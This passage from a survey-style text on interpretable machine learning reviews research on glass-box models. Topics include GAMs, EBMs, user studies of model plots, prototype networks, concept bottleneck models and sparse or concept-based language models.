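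Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, show that noise also raises the Rashomon ratio by leading analysts to choose simpler model classes, as Rudin argues. They also found that the good models' predictions tend to differ more from one another as the outcomes become noisier. Noise therefore makes it easier to find an accurate, readable model but harder to know which of several such models to believe.

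Semenova, Rudin and Parr gradually enlarged a class of models, for example by allowing deeper decision trees. On all 52 datasets they tested, the lowest training error fell at first while the Rashomon ratio stayed about the same or grew, but beyond some size the error barely improved and the ratio shrank. They found that this turning point is often a good place to stop enlarging the class.

They also suggest an easy test. If several standard algorithms predict about equally well without overfitting, a large Rashomon set may be the reason, and a readable model is worth searching for. The audit's data clearly pass this test. But agreement is only a hint, since all the algorithms may have missed the same pattern. Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can be computationally very hard, and a simple model is not always readable.

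Noise could also weaken foundation models in particular. Cheng and colleagues discard artificial training tables whose outcomes are too hard to predict. They warn that their model may therefore do worse on real data with weak signals, which they say are common, but they have not yet measured this effect.

### Does an additive structure help when the data shift?

All the results so far, apart from BeyondArena's, come from test rows that resemble the training rows. An additive model might have an advantage when they differ, because it can combine the effects it has learned for each feature separately. Suppose the table of disease risks from the first section had no old smokers in the training data. From the other three groups, an additive model would learn to add 1 percentage point for age and 2 for smoking to the young non-smokers' 1%, and would predict 4% for old smokers. This would be right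 if the true effects were additive, but the true risk in that table is 8%, twice the prediction.

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested the idea by comparing CoGA2M with LightGBM. They started from 48 TALENT regression datasets with only numerical features and removed regions from the training data as follows:

1. Choose a compact region inside the data, and set aside its rows for testing.
2. Train a simple model on the remaining rows, and measure how well it predicts inside the region. They used either nearest neighbours or a support vector machine, which fits a smooth function.
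3. Use an evolutionary search to move and reshape the region so that the predictions get worse, and save each harder version.
4. Train CoGA2M and LightGBM on the rows outside the hardest regions, and compare their scores inside those regions with their scores on ordinary test data.

This produced usable regions for 40 datasets. The models were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average outcome, and negative for worse ones. The final comparison covered only 22 of the datasets, because Dimitriadis and colleagues left out 12 on which both models scored below 0 inside the regions, 3 on which both scored above 0.9, and 3 that neither model had learned well in the first place.

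CoGA2M's score fell by less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets. On average, it fell by 0.247 less, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048 to 0.488. The p value was 0.006 from bootstrapping, which resamples the datasets, and 0.023 from a t-test. Two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury data, account for more than 60% of the total difference. CoGA2M's median advantage was about 0.12, about half the average.

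The exclusions weaken the result further. LightGBM scored better on 8 of the 12 datasets where both models failed inside the regions. On two datasets about computer activity, CoGA2M scored −111 and −232, compared with about −5.5 for LightGBM on each. A score of −232 means that the squared error was 233 times as large as the error from always predicting the average. Adding these two datasets to the 22 would turn the average difference heavily against CoGA2M. Overall, CoGA2M usually degraded less than LightGBM but sometimes failed far more severely, and those failures may matter more to someone who deploys a model.

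The test also cannot isolate the effect of additivity. CoGA2M is smooth and includes every pair of features, while LightGBM makes abrupt steps and allows interactions among many features. Either difference could explain the results. An EBM is additive apart from its pairwise terms but also makes abrupt steps, so it might not share CoGA2M's advantage.

Dimitriadis and colleagues studied only shifts in which the test cases come from an unfamiliar region but the relationship between features and outcome stays the same. The asthma problem in the pneumonia data involves a change in that relationship. If a hospital stopped giving asthmatics intensive care, their risk would rise even though their features stayed the same. Additivity does not protect a model against this kind of shift.

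In the cardiovascular audit, the shift was natural and much milder. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their 2022 models, without refitting, to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, using only features collected in both surveys. The EBM's AUC fell by 0.0016, from 0.8411 to 0.8395, and TabICL's fell by 0.0009, from 0.8420 to 0.8411. Both drops are tiny and give no sign that the EBM's structure made it more robust.

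## Do people understand these models better?

If a glass-box model is less accurate, it should benefit its users in some other way. Researchers who test this mostly measure whether people can predict what the model will do, notice its mistakes and make better decisions with its help, and how much they trust it. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that nobody can measure interpretability directly. They recommend changing one aspect of a model at a time and observing how people's behaviour changes.

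### Pricing apartments with a visible model

They did this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants used a linear model to help them estimate the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. The model had either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants could see the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. Nearly all the apartments got the same rounded prediction from both models, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

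In the first experiment, 1,250 people worked through 12 apartments each. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. A further group had no model. People who could see the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. The weights were easy to use, at $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. People who could see all eight weights were the worst at guessing, behind even those who saw no weights.

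Being able to predict the model's output did not help people use the model. On ordinary apartments, the group with the visible two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than the group with the eight-feature black box. On average, both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions. Having any model made people more accurate, but seeing how it worked did not improve their accuracy further.

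People with the visible two-feature model rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-feature black box did. This difference disappeared in the second experiment, which repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured trust by how far participants changed their minds:

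weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $600,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $800,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice again did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Telling people that the predictions came from a human expert made no significant difference either.

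### Noticing mistakes

The last apartment in the first experiment was a made-up one with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it much too high because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. Although people who could see the model's weights had the information to spot the error, their own estimates stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those of people with a black box. The second experiment gave the same result, but the third, in which participants estimated every price themselves before seeing any model, did not.

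Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. They tested this in the fourth experiment by warning half of 800 new participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the weights again corrected the model less when they weren't warned, but there was no significant difference among those who were. A system that flags unusual cases, or asks users for their own judgement first, might therefore avoid most of the harm.

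These participants were laypeople using linear models, so the results may not apply to a doctor reading a GAM. The experiments also concern people who handle one case at a time. The researchers, however, used the weights to see how much a bathroom added to the predicted price, predict where the model would fail, and design an apartment to trigger that failure. Similarly, a team found the asthma pattern by reading a model before any hospital relied on it. The experiments are evidence against showing a model's workings by default to everyone who uses it, but not against having an auditor read them.

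### Data scientists reading GAM plots

Auditors can also miss visible problems. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), co-written by developers of InterpretML, describes a study in which 11 data scientists worked with 1994 census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built several common data problems into the records. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This made the predictions spike at age 38.

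Of the 11 data scientists, six had a GAM from InterpretML and five had SHAP plots of a similarly accurate boosted-tree model. Only four showed any suspicion about the ages. One GAM user noticed that age 38 had the largest effect, could not say why, and concluded that it "makes sense". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, although they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

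The same researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. GAM users answered more questions about their plots correctly than SHAP users did and reported less mental effort. This favours GAMs, but the questions mainly tested whether people could read the plots, for instance by picking out the third most important feature. When asked what the score on the vertical axis of a feature's plot represented, only 1.9% of respondents across both tools described it accurately, and 7.5% were partly right. Many others thought it was the model's prediction or the outcome itself. In a GAM for yes/no outcomes, the score is the feature's contribution in log-odds.

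For about half of the respondents, the researchers rearranged the feature names in some of the plots, so that the least important features seemed to matter most. These respondents had less confidence in the model, and GAM users ended up more sceptical than SHAP users. People were therefore not accepting the plots blindly. But the nonsensical plots did not significantly change their ratings of whether the model was ready for use, and about two thirds of all respondents gave a favourable rating.

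Everyone in the survey had plots, so it could not show whether plots are better than no plots. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 119 practitioners that added this comparison. The practitioners were given the same census data, again with false ages of 38, and answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

| What participants had | Correct answers | Minutes taken | Mental effort, from 1 to 7 |
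|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made plots | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| EBM plots | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP plots | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Interactive tool with an EBM | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The scores with plots are even worse than they look, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct and random guessing would score 40% on average. The researchers attribute the low scores to people settling for an answer that seems good enough, which they can get quickly from a ready-made plot. People with plots were also more confident in their answers than people without plots.

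The group without ready-made plots had hints with code for measuring feature importance and calculating partial dependence, and its members wrote their own code much more often than the other groups did. The experiment therefore compares explanations that people received with explanations that they had to assemble. It also included wrong options that looked right on the plots, which may have put people who relied on the plots at a particular disadvantage. The results show that people given EBM plots won't necessarily use the information in them, not that the plots contain less information than raw code.

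The follow-up also weakens the case for GAMs over SHAP. The EBM group scored only two percentage points higher than the SHAP group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The questions were harder than those in the 2020 survey, so GAM plots may still be easier to read even if they don't lead to better conclusions.

The reported results are more favourable for doctors. *NODE-GAM* (2021), which introduces a neural GAM, cites a 2020 clinical user study by Hegselmann and colleagues as showing that doctors can interpret GAMs. Unlike most readers of census plots, doctors know roughly what many of the curves should look like, as the physician who edited the sepsis model did. But a doctor who can interpret a curve may still follow a bad prediction on a busy ward, so a test of interpretation alone cannot show that patients are treated better.

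### Measuring the effort of reading

Another line of research measures how much mental effort, or cognitive load, a plot demands. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, count visual chunks, the stretches of a curve between one change of direction and the next. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. They estimated the load of a whole explanation by how much it adds to the logarithm of the reading time:

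0.039 × chunks in curved graphs + 0.071 × straight-line graphs + 0.048 × bars

The bars show the weights of linear features in a single chart. The multipliers come from a test in which 305 people studied explanations of house prices for as long as they needed to memorise them. A straight line in its own graph added more than a bar did, and a bar added slightly more than one chunk of a curve.

This formula is only a rough guide. The statistical model behind it explained just 34% of the variation in reading time (on a logarithmic scale), even after allowing for participants' age and how well they remembered the graphs. It also could not properly separate the time added by an extra bend from the time added by an extra graph, because the number of chunks in an explanation rose almost in proportion to the number of curved graphs.

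Abdul and colleagues then used the measure to simplify a GAM of Boston house prices with 12 features. Their method smooths some curves, turns others into bars and drops unhelpful features. In the main study, nearly 400 people saw the full GAM, the simplified version or a short linear model drawn entirely as bars. The full GAM took longest to read, and people were worst at redrawing it from memory. But when they could see the plots again, they were best at using the full GAM to work out how much a change in a feature would change the predicted price. They were worst at this with the linear model, and the simplified GAM was in between.

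The plot that was hardest to memorise was also the most useful for answering what-if questions. An analyst who simplified a model to reduce reading time could therefore make it less useful to someone who has the plots on a screen and doesn't need to memorise them.

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, looked for a measure of effort for single curves. They fitted three kinds of GAM to 20 datasets, chose 144 of the resulting curves and removed all labels and context. Then 57 people rated the mental effort each curve required, from 1 to 9. The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs:

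effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

Three GAMs' curves for the same feature had 6, 4 and 50 kinks, for which the formula gives efforts of 4.4, 3.9 and 7.1. Because the formula uses a logarithm, each extra kink adds less effort than the one before. The first kink adds about 0.95, and the fiftieth adds less than 0.03.

The formula explained 86.4% of the variation in the curves' average ratings, but it is less reliable for individual people. When participants chose the more demanding of two curves, the formula matched their choice 75% of the time, contradicted it 16% of the time and gave a tie in the rest. Even the participants' average ratings matched these individual choices only 80% of the time. In a preliminary analysis, Kruschel and colleagues found that more people misread values from the curves that the formula rated as demanding, so the ratings probably reflect a real difficulty.

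Both teams selected people who could read charts. Kruschel and colleagues excluded 26 of 83 recruits for missing at least one of five questions about line graphs. Only about a fifth of the people who attempted Abdul and colleagues' main study passed its screening test. A bank customer who wants to know why a loan application failed might find any of these plots much harder to read than the participants did.

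### Jagged curves and smooth hills

These results give some support to the objection that people can look at an EBM's jagged curves and surfaces without understanding them. An EBM curve made of hundreds of small steps can easily have dozens of kinks. The model's pair surfaces may be even harder to understand, but neither measure covers them. Abdul and colleagues point out that a measure for heat maps would have to account for areas and small differences in colour. CALM's developers found that people using a GA2M's curves and heat maps answered only about a third of questions correctly, though the study had weaknesses.

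But a kink can also be the most useful part of a plot, as the false spike at age 38 was for the data scientists looking for evidence of an error. A smoother curve would have been easier to read but would have made the error harder to find, just as a spline obscured the effect of missing lung measurements by spreading it over a wide range. Smoothing helps a reader only if it removes noise and leaves errors and real jumps visible.

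Koike takes the objection further than most by requiring every part of the model to have a simple shape. A Bivariate Additive Model (BAM) is a sum of two-feature surfaces, with no separate one-feature curves:

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(u1, v1) + ... + fn(un, vn)

Here u and v are the two features that a surface uses, and each surface is a single bell-shaped hill, or a valley if its height is negative:

f(u, v) = a × exp(−(s² + t²)/2)

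The height at the centre is a. The values s and t are distances from the centre along two perpendicular axes, measured in units of the hill's width. The hill can be tilted, and its width can differ in each of the four directions, so one side may be steep and the opposite side gentle.

Suppose an untilted hill has a height of 2 in log-odds and is centred at age 70 and a blood pressure of 160. Its width is 10 years towards younger ages and 20 units towards higher pressures. A patient aged 60 with a pressure of 180 is one width away in each direction, so the hill adds 2 × exp(−1), or about 0.74. At age 40 and the same pressure, it adds only about 0.01. Eight numbers describe the whole surface (one height, two coordinates for the centre, one angle and four widths), while a pair table in an EBM can have thousands of cells.

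The algorithm also chooses the features during training. Each input to a hill starts as a weighted average of all the features, and the algorithm gradually shifts the weight onto a single feature. It then fixes that choice and keeps adjusting the hills. If both inputs end up as the same feature, the hill becomes a one-feature curve. The result depends on the random starting point, so Koike trains each model ten times and keeps the version with the lowest training error.

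A BAM that predicts survival on the Titanic uses only three hills. One raises the predicted chances of women in first class, one lowers those of older passengers in third class, and one raises those of women travelling without a spouse or siblings. For one passenger, the hills contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 to the log-odds of survival. With the intercept of −0.010, the total is about −1.92, which is a 13% chance of survival.

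Koike compared a BAM of 15 hills with other models on six datasets. The first three rows below show root mean squared error (lower is better), and the last three show AUC (higher is better).

| Dataset | Linear model | EBM without pairs | BAM | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bicycle rentals | 141.9 | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
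| Titanic survival | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Income | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

Koike describes BAM's accuracy as comparable to that of standard GAMs. This is fair on average, but the average depends heavily on the bicycle data, where interactions are strong. BAM did worse than the EBM without pairwise interactions on four of the six datasets, and on diabetes it did no better than the linear model. Its lead on the Titanic data is much smaller than the variation between test folds.

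BAM is less accurate than the EBM with pairs, but it leaves less to inspect. The EBM was allowed five pairs per feature, so on the bicycle data, with 13 features, it could have 13 curves and 65 surfaces. BAM had 15 surfaces, and its error was about a third higher than the EBM's. Koike also found that BAM's accuracy generally improved with more hills, so an analyst can decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter inspection.

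In a GAM, one plot shows everything the model does with a feature on its own, and BAM loses this convenience. In the Titanic model, being female appears in two hills, and its effect depends on class in one and on family in the other. To find the effect of age in a larger BAM, a reader would have to add up every hill that involves age. Overlapping hills and valleys could also largely cancel out, as correlated curves do in a GAM, and Koike leaves this problem to future work. Koike did not test BAM with readers, so the claim that its simpler surfaces are easier to audit is plausible but unproven.

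### What a count of curves can tell us

A count of hills, curves or kinks is easy to calculate and gives a reasonable idea of how much there is to look at. It is most useful for choosing between models that predict equally well. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that many GAMs with similar accuracy look different, and proposes choosing among them to suit the individual user. If curves from two equally accurate models have 4 and 50 kinks and nobody can explain the extra ones, the simpler curve is probably the better one to show.

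Counts become less informative when the models differ in more than one way. Suppose one model has a single curve with ten kinks and another has ten curves with one kink each. Abdul and colleagues' count gives 11 chunks for the first and 20 for the second. Kruschel and colleagues' formula gives an effort of 5.0 for the single curve and 2.7 for each of the ten, but they offer no rule for combining the ten scores. The first model might be easier to read as a whole, but someone who only needs to check one feature might find the second easier.

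How well people understand a model depends on what they already know as well as the number of curves. *Incremental XAI* (2024) criticises methods that simplify one explanation at a time for neglecting people's ability to build up knowledge. A doctor who uses the same 30 curves every day may come to know them well, while a first-time user may struggle with three. Showing fewer curves also won't help someone who thinks the vertical axis shows the prediction.

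A model with fewer terms can also hide what an auditor needs to see. Dropping the asthma column from the pneumonia data would have left fewer terms to read, but it would also have removed the one that made the problem obvious. To find out whether readers understand a model well enough to audit it, researchers can plant a known error in the data, as Kaur and colleagues did with the false ages, and count how many of the intended readers find it.

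## Which problems do glass-box methods fail to cover?

The glass-box models described so far need a table with meaningful columns, and they treat the outcome as depending on those columns mostly one or two at a time. But some outcomes depend on many columns jointly. Images and text consist of numbers that mean little individually, and a language model has no single outcome to predict. An auditor may also have to judge someone else's black box.

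### Interactions among many features

Suppose three features are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the features are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| x1, x2 | Label if x3 = 0 | Label if x3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row contains one 0 and one 1, so someone who knows x1 and x2 has only an even chance of guessing the label. The same holds for the other two pairs of features. Every one-feature curve and every pair surface is therefore flat, and a GA2M predicts 0.5 for every case, however much data it has.

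A GA2M can represent two-feature parity in a single pair table, but it has no term for three-feature parity. Lengerich and colleagues show that any interaction between two yes/no features is a multiple of two-feature parity once the main effects are removed. This holds even for interactions that look different, such as "both are true" and "at least one is true".

A decision tree that tests all three features solves three-feature parity with 8 leaves. For the parity of 20 features, it needs 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million, and at least one training row for each. Tree algorithms that choose one split at a time may fail even with three features, because no first split reduces the error. CALM, the model with regional curves, has the same problem. It could represent three-feature parity with four regions, where x3 raises the prediction in two and lowers it in the other two. But its search accepts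 a split only if that split alone makes the curves in each half more alike, and after a split on x1, each half still has as many rising curves as falling ones.

Black boxes also struggle with parity, even though the rule can be stated in a sentence. *Reconstruction of Pairwise Interactions using Energy-Based Models* (2020) ranks parity functions among the hardest to learn from data. A GAM with a single zigzag curve can predict parity perfectly, even for 20 features, but the analyst must first think to add a column that counts the ones.

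Multiplication is a more common source of high-order interactions. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) compared EBMs with XGBoost on equations from physics, most of them products or fractions of products, and found that pair terms closed only part of the gap between the two. Modelling the logarithm of the outcome, as with house prices, makes many such formulas additive, but all the quantities must be positive, and the analyst must suspect a product to think of trying it.

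*Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) tested EBMs on artificial functions with interactions among a chosen number of features. The EBMs did about as well as any model limited to pairwise interactions could. On one family of three-feature functions, an EBM's error was 0.206 standard deviations of the outcome, about twelve times the 0.017 of MJBoost, a boosted model that can learn larger interactions. The EBM still explained about 96% of the variance, which would be enough for many uses.

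The EBM did no better than predicting the mean when the target was a pure product of five or six inputs. Such a product is a continuous version of parity. If the inputs are independent and average zero, the product still averages zero when any two of them are fixed. MJBoost explained only about 69% of the variance with five inputs and 33% with six.

Extending a GA2M to groups of three or more features quickly increases the number of possible terms. Twenty features form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four. Zhang and colleagues give this growth as a reason why additive models usually stop at pairs. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) adds that functions of three features are harder to draw, which helps explain why models with these larger terms never became popular.

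Terms that combine more features also make a model harder to analyse by computer. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) fitted neural additive models to bicycle rentals and calculated explanations of individual predictions with a mathematical guarantee. Going from pairs of features to triples raised the accuracy score from 0.916 to 0.918 and the average time per explanation from about 4 minutes to 15. A model with groups of four is still formally a glass box, though few people could read it. Its accuracy score reached 0.930, but only 32% of the cases got a usable explanation within an hour.

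### Inputs that mean nothing on their own

Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out that one can swap two columns of a table without losing information, whereas the meaning of a pixel or word depends on its neighbours. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A GAM would have a curve for each, including one for the amount of red in row 90, column 40. If a bird in the picture moves slightly to the left, that pixel shows feathers where it used to show the beak, so its curve doesn't describe either part of the bird.

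Text has the same problem if each column holds the word at a given position. Counting words gives more meaningful columns, such as how often a complaint mentions a refund. But counts ignore word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have identical counts.

The usual fix is to put a neural network in front of the readable model. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes the main designs for images as variations on one pipeline. An encoder turns the picture into a long list of numbers that mean nothing individually. A middle layer converts these into scores for things people are supposed to recognise, and a linear layer adds up the weighted scores. The designs differ in what the scores represent, which is resemblance to stored examples in prototype networks and the presence of named properties in concept bottleneck models.

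### Prototype networks

ProtoPNet, published in 2019, started this line of work. It classifies a picture in three steps:

1. The encoder describes each patch of the picture with a list of numbers.
2. The network compares every patch with each of its prototypes, which are lists of the same kind, and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
3. The last layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up for each class. The class with the highest total wins.

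Training first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. It then replaces each prototype with the numbers for the most similar patch in the training pictures, so that the user can be shown that patch, and refits the last layer. The user sees, for example, that a patch of this bird resembles a wing from a training picture, and how much the resemblance added to the total. The user can follow this addition as easily as a doctor's point score.

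However, what counts as a resemblance depends on the encoder. Hoffmann and colleagues raised this objection in 2021, and Baniecki and Biecek demonstrated it by giving a bird classifier prototypes taken from pictures of cars. The classifier still identified bird species with 85% accuracy. A person would find it absurd to recognise a bird by its likeness to part of a car, but the encoder's numbers for the two were similar enough for the classifier to do so.

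This model was altered on purpose, so ordinary prototypes may not be equally strange. Still, the result shows that high accuracy is no evidence that a network's measure of similarity matches its users' judgment. The mismatch would be harder to notice with real bird patches, because someone who sees two wings side by side will assume that the network compared wings. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias.

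Tests have also found problems in unaltered networks. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that ProtoPNet's prototypes mostly captured low-level traits of the image rather than parts of objects. A person could often guess what a prototype stood for from one picture, but the closest patches in other training pictures often contradicted the guess because a single prototype mixed several concepts. Removing poor prototypes helped only slightly, and less than ProtoPNet's developers had reported.

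Researchers are still trying to fix these basic faults. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) calls a prototype inconsistent if the patches that activate it most include two sizeable groups with different visual features, and splits such prototypes in two with the user's help. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) combined ProtoPNet with a modern encoder and showed two pictures in which the prototypes mostly highlighted the background. The paper's own method picked out the head, wings, tail and legs.

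*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) addresses another fault, in which several prototypes settle on the same region of the image. Training rewards correct classification, so every prototype moves towards the most informative region, and mild penalties for overlap don't stop it. The paper proposes forcing the prototypes apart geometrically, which should make them cover different regions, but distinct prototypes can still be meaningless to people.

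In medicine, "prototype" now means quite different things. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, found that some models predict from prototypes that have no explicit meaning. Others point to a region of a scan or retrieve a whole earlier patient case. A doctor can usefully look up that patient's diagnosis and treatment, but still has to trust that the two cases are alike in a relevant way.

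### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced under that name in 2020, explain predictions with named concepts instead of examples. People first label the training pictures with concepts, such as "striped wing" or "curved beak". A network learns to score each concept, and a second model, often linear, predicts the class from these scores alone. If the network misses a striped wing, a user can correct the score and see how the prediction changes.

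Labelling is expensive, but two groups showed in 2023 that software could generate the list of concepts, which made the method feasible for large image collections. Leakage is harder to solve. It occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond the concept itself. Suppose two species of bird both have striped wings, but the network scores one 0.90 and the other 0.98 because their legs differ in colour. The second model can learn to tell the species apart by this difference. A reader would then see "striped wing" given as the reason for a decision that depended on leg colour.

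*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) identifies two sources of leaked information, the class label and the other concepts. It warns that leaky models may be unsafe in clinics. Its measures of leakage were also good predictors of how differently models perform when users correct their concepts.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.90 and 0.98. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this method as an improvised form of the bottleneck the original design was supposed to have. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), 0/1 concepts reduce leakage but do not eliminate it. For instance, the network could consistently mark striped wings as absent for one species. The concept embedding model instead gives each concept a list of numbers, which improves accuracy but leaves more room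 for leakage.

Some researchers now doubt that leakage is always bad. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) considers cases where the named concepts do not contain enough information to determine the answer. It tests a model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. Standard measures would rate this model above one without leakage, so the paper questions whether leakage makes it less interpretable. It also acknowledges that those measures may not detect whether a model reasons about the concepts as an expert would.

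When a model has a separate channel for information beyond its named concepts, a reader can see how much of a prediction those concepts leave unexplained. If that information is instead mixed into the score for a concept such as striped wings, the reader gets a false reason for the prediction and no warning that it is false.

### Turning images and text into columns

A hospital could apply the same idea to its existing tabular models. A language model might read doctors' notes and fill in columns such as "short of breath at rest", which an EBM could then use along with age and blood pressure. The EBM's curves would still describe its calculations exactly, and experts could still check and edit them. But the curve for breathlessness would show the effect of the language model's answer, which may differ from the effect of the symptom.

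Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are breathless, and their risk of death is 30%, compared with 10% for the others. The extractor finds 160 of the 200 and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800. If its errors are unrelated to risk, 23.3% of the flagged patients and 11.1% of the rest will die. The model would show breathlessness adding about 12 percentage points of risk when it really adds 20. This estimate would change if the hospital adopted a new style of note-taking, even if the patients stayed the same.

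Readers of ordinary tables already trust instruments they do not understand, such as laboratory analysers, because somebody has checked the readings. An extractor needs similar checks. Doctors could read a few hundred notes and compare their answers with the extractor's, separately for each hospital and patient group. Keeping the outcome out of the extractor's training also prevents one form of leakage, in which the extractor learns to encode a forecast of death in the column for breathlessness.

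Such a hybrid is most useful when experts can name in advance what matters in a note or a picture, because it loses whatever they can't name. If the diagnosis from a skin photograph depends on a texture that has no agreed description, a GAM on named columns may be much less accurate than the full network. Adding unnamed columns to recover the accuracy would make the curves unreadable again.

### Language models built to be readable

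Language models have all the difficulties above at once. A word's meaning depends on its context, the relevant interactions can span many pages, and the model makes a new prediction for each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Researchers have tried to make parts of these models readable by changing the training process.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand, which left each unit with few connections to trace. They gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at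 its average activity. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall error.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

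Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average and predicted that the model would then omit a closing bracket. The model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability. As with the asthma term in the pneumonia model, examining the mechanism revealed a flaw that average accuracy did not show.

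Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They spent about one researcher's working day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. They consider it infeasible to build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, this way. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) likewise says that making sparse models large enough to recover the ability lost to sparsity is currently impractical.

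Even a sparse model is only partly readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights from one of OpenAI's sparse models. They removed a weight, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

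| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparsity made the share of weights with a short rule that passed reliably about six times larger. Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model had no such rule. Some of them may need a longer description or make sense only in combination.

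### Steerling-8B and its concepts

The company Guide Labs has taken an approach closer to concept bottlenecks, at a much larger scale. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls its Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters, the largest public language model that is interpretable by design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. An automated pipeline labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine. A largely standard network processes the text, and an added module then rewrites the network's final internal state as a sum. The score for each possible next token is therefore also a sum:

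score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The named part is the sum of the labelled concepts' contributions. The model learns the unnamed concepts by itself, and the remainder is whatever the concepts don't capture. As in a GAM, the parts add up exactly, and a user can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 89% of the scores in the final version, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. Suppose a token's score of 5.0 consists of 2.5 from named concepts, 2.0 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. By their measure, concepts account for 90% of the score, although only half of it comes from concepts with names.

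The network that determines which concepts are active remains a black box. Madsen and colleagues "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". A reader can learn that the concept "state elections" raised a word's score, but not how the network identified state elections as the topic of the text.

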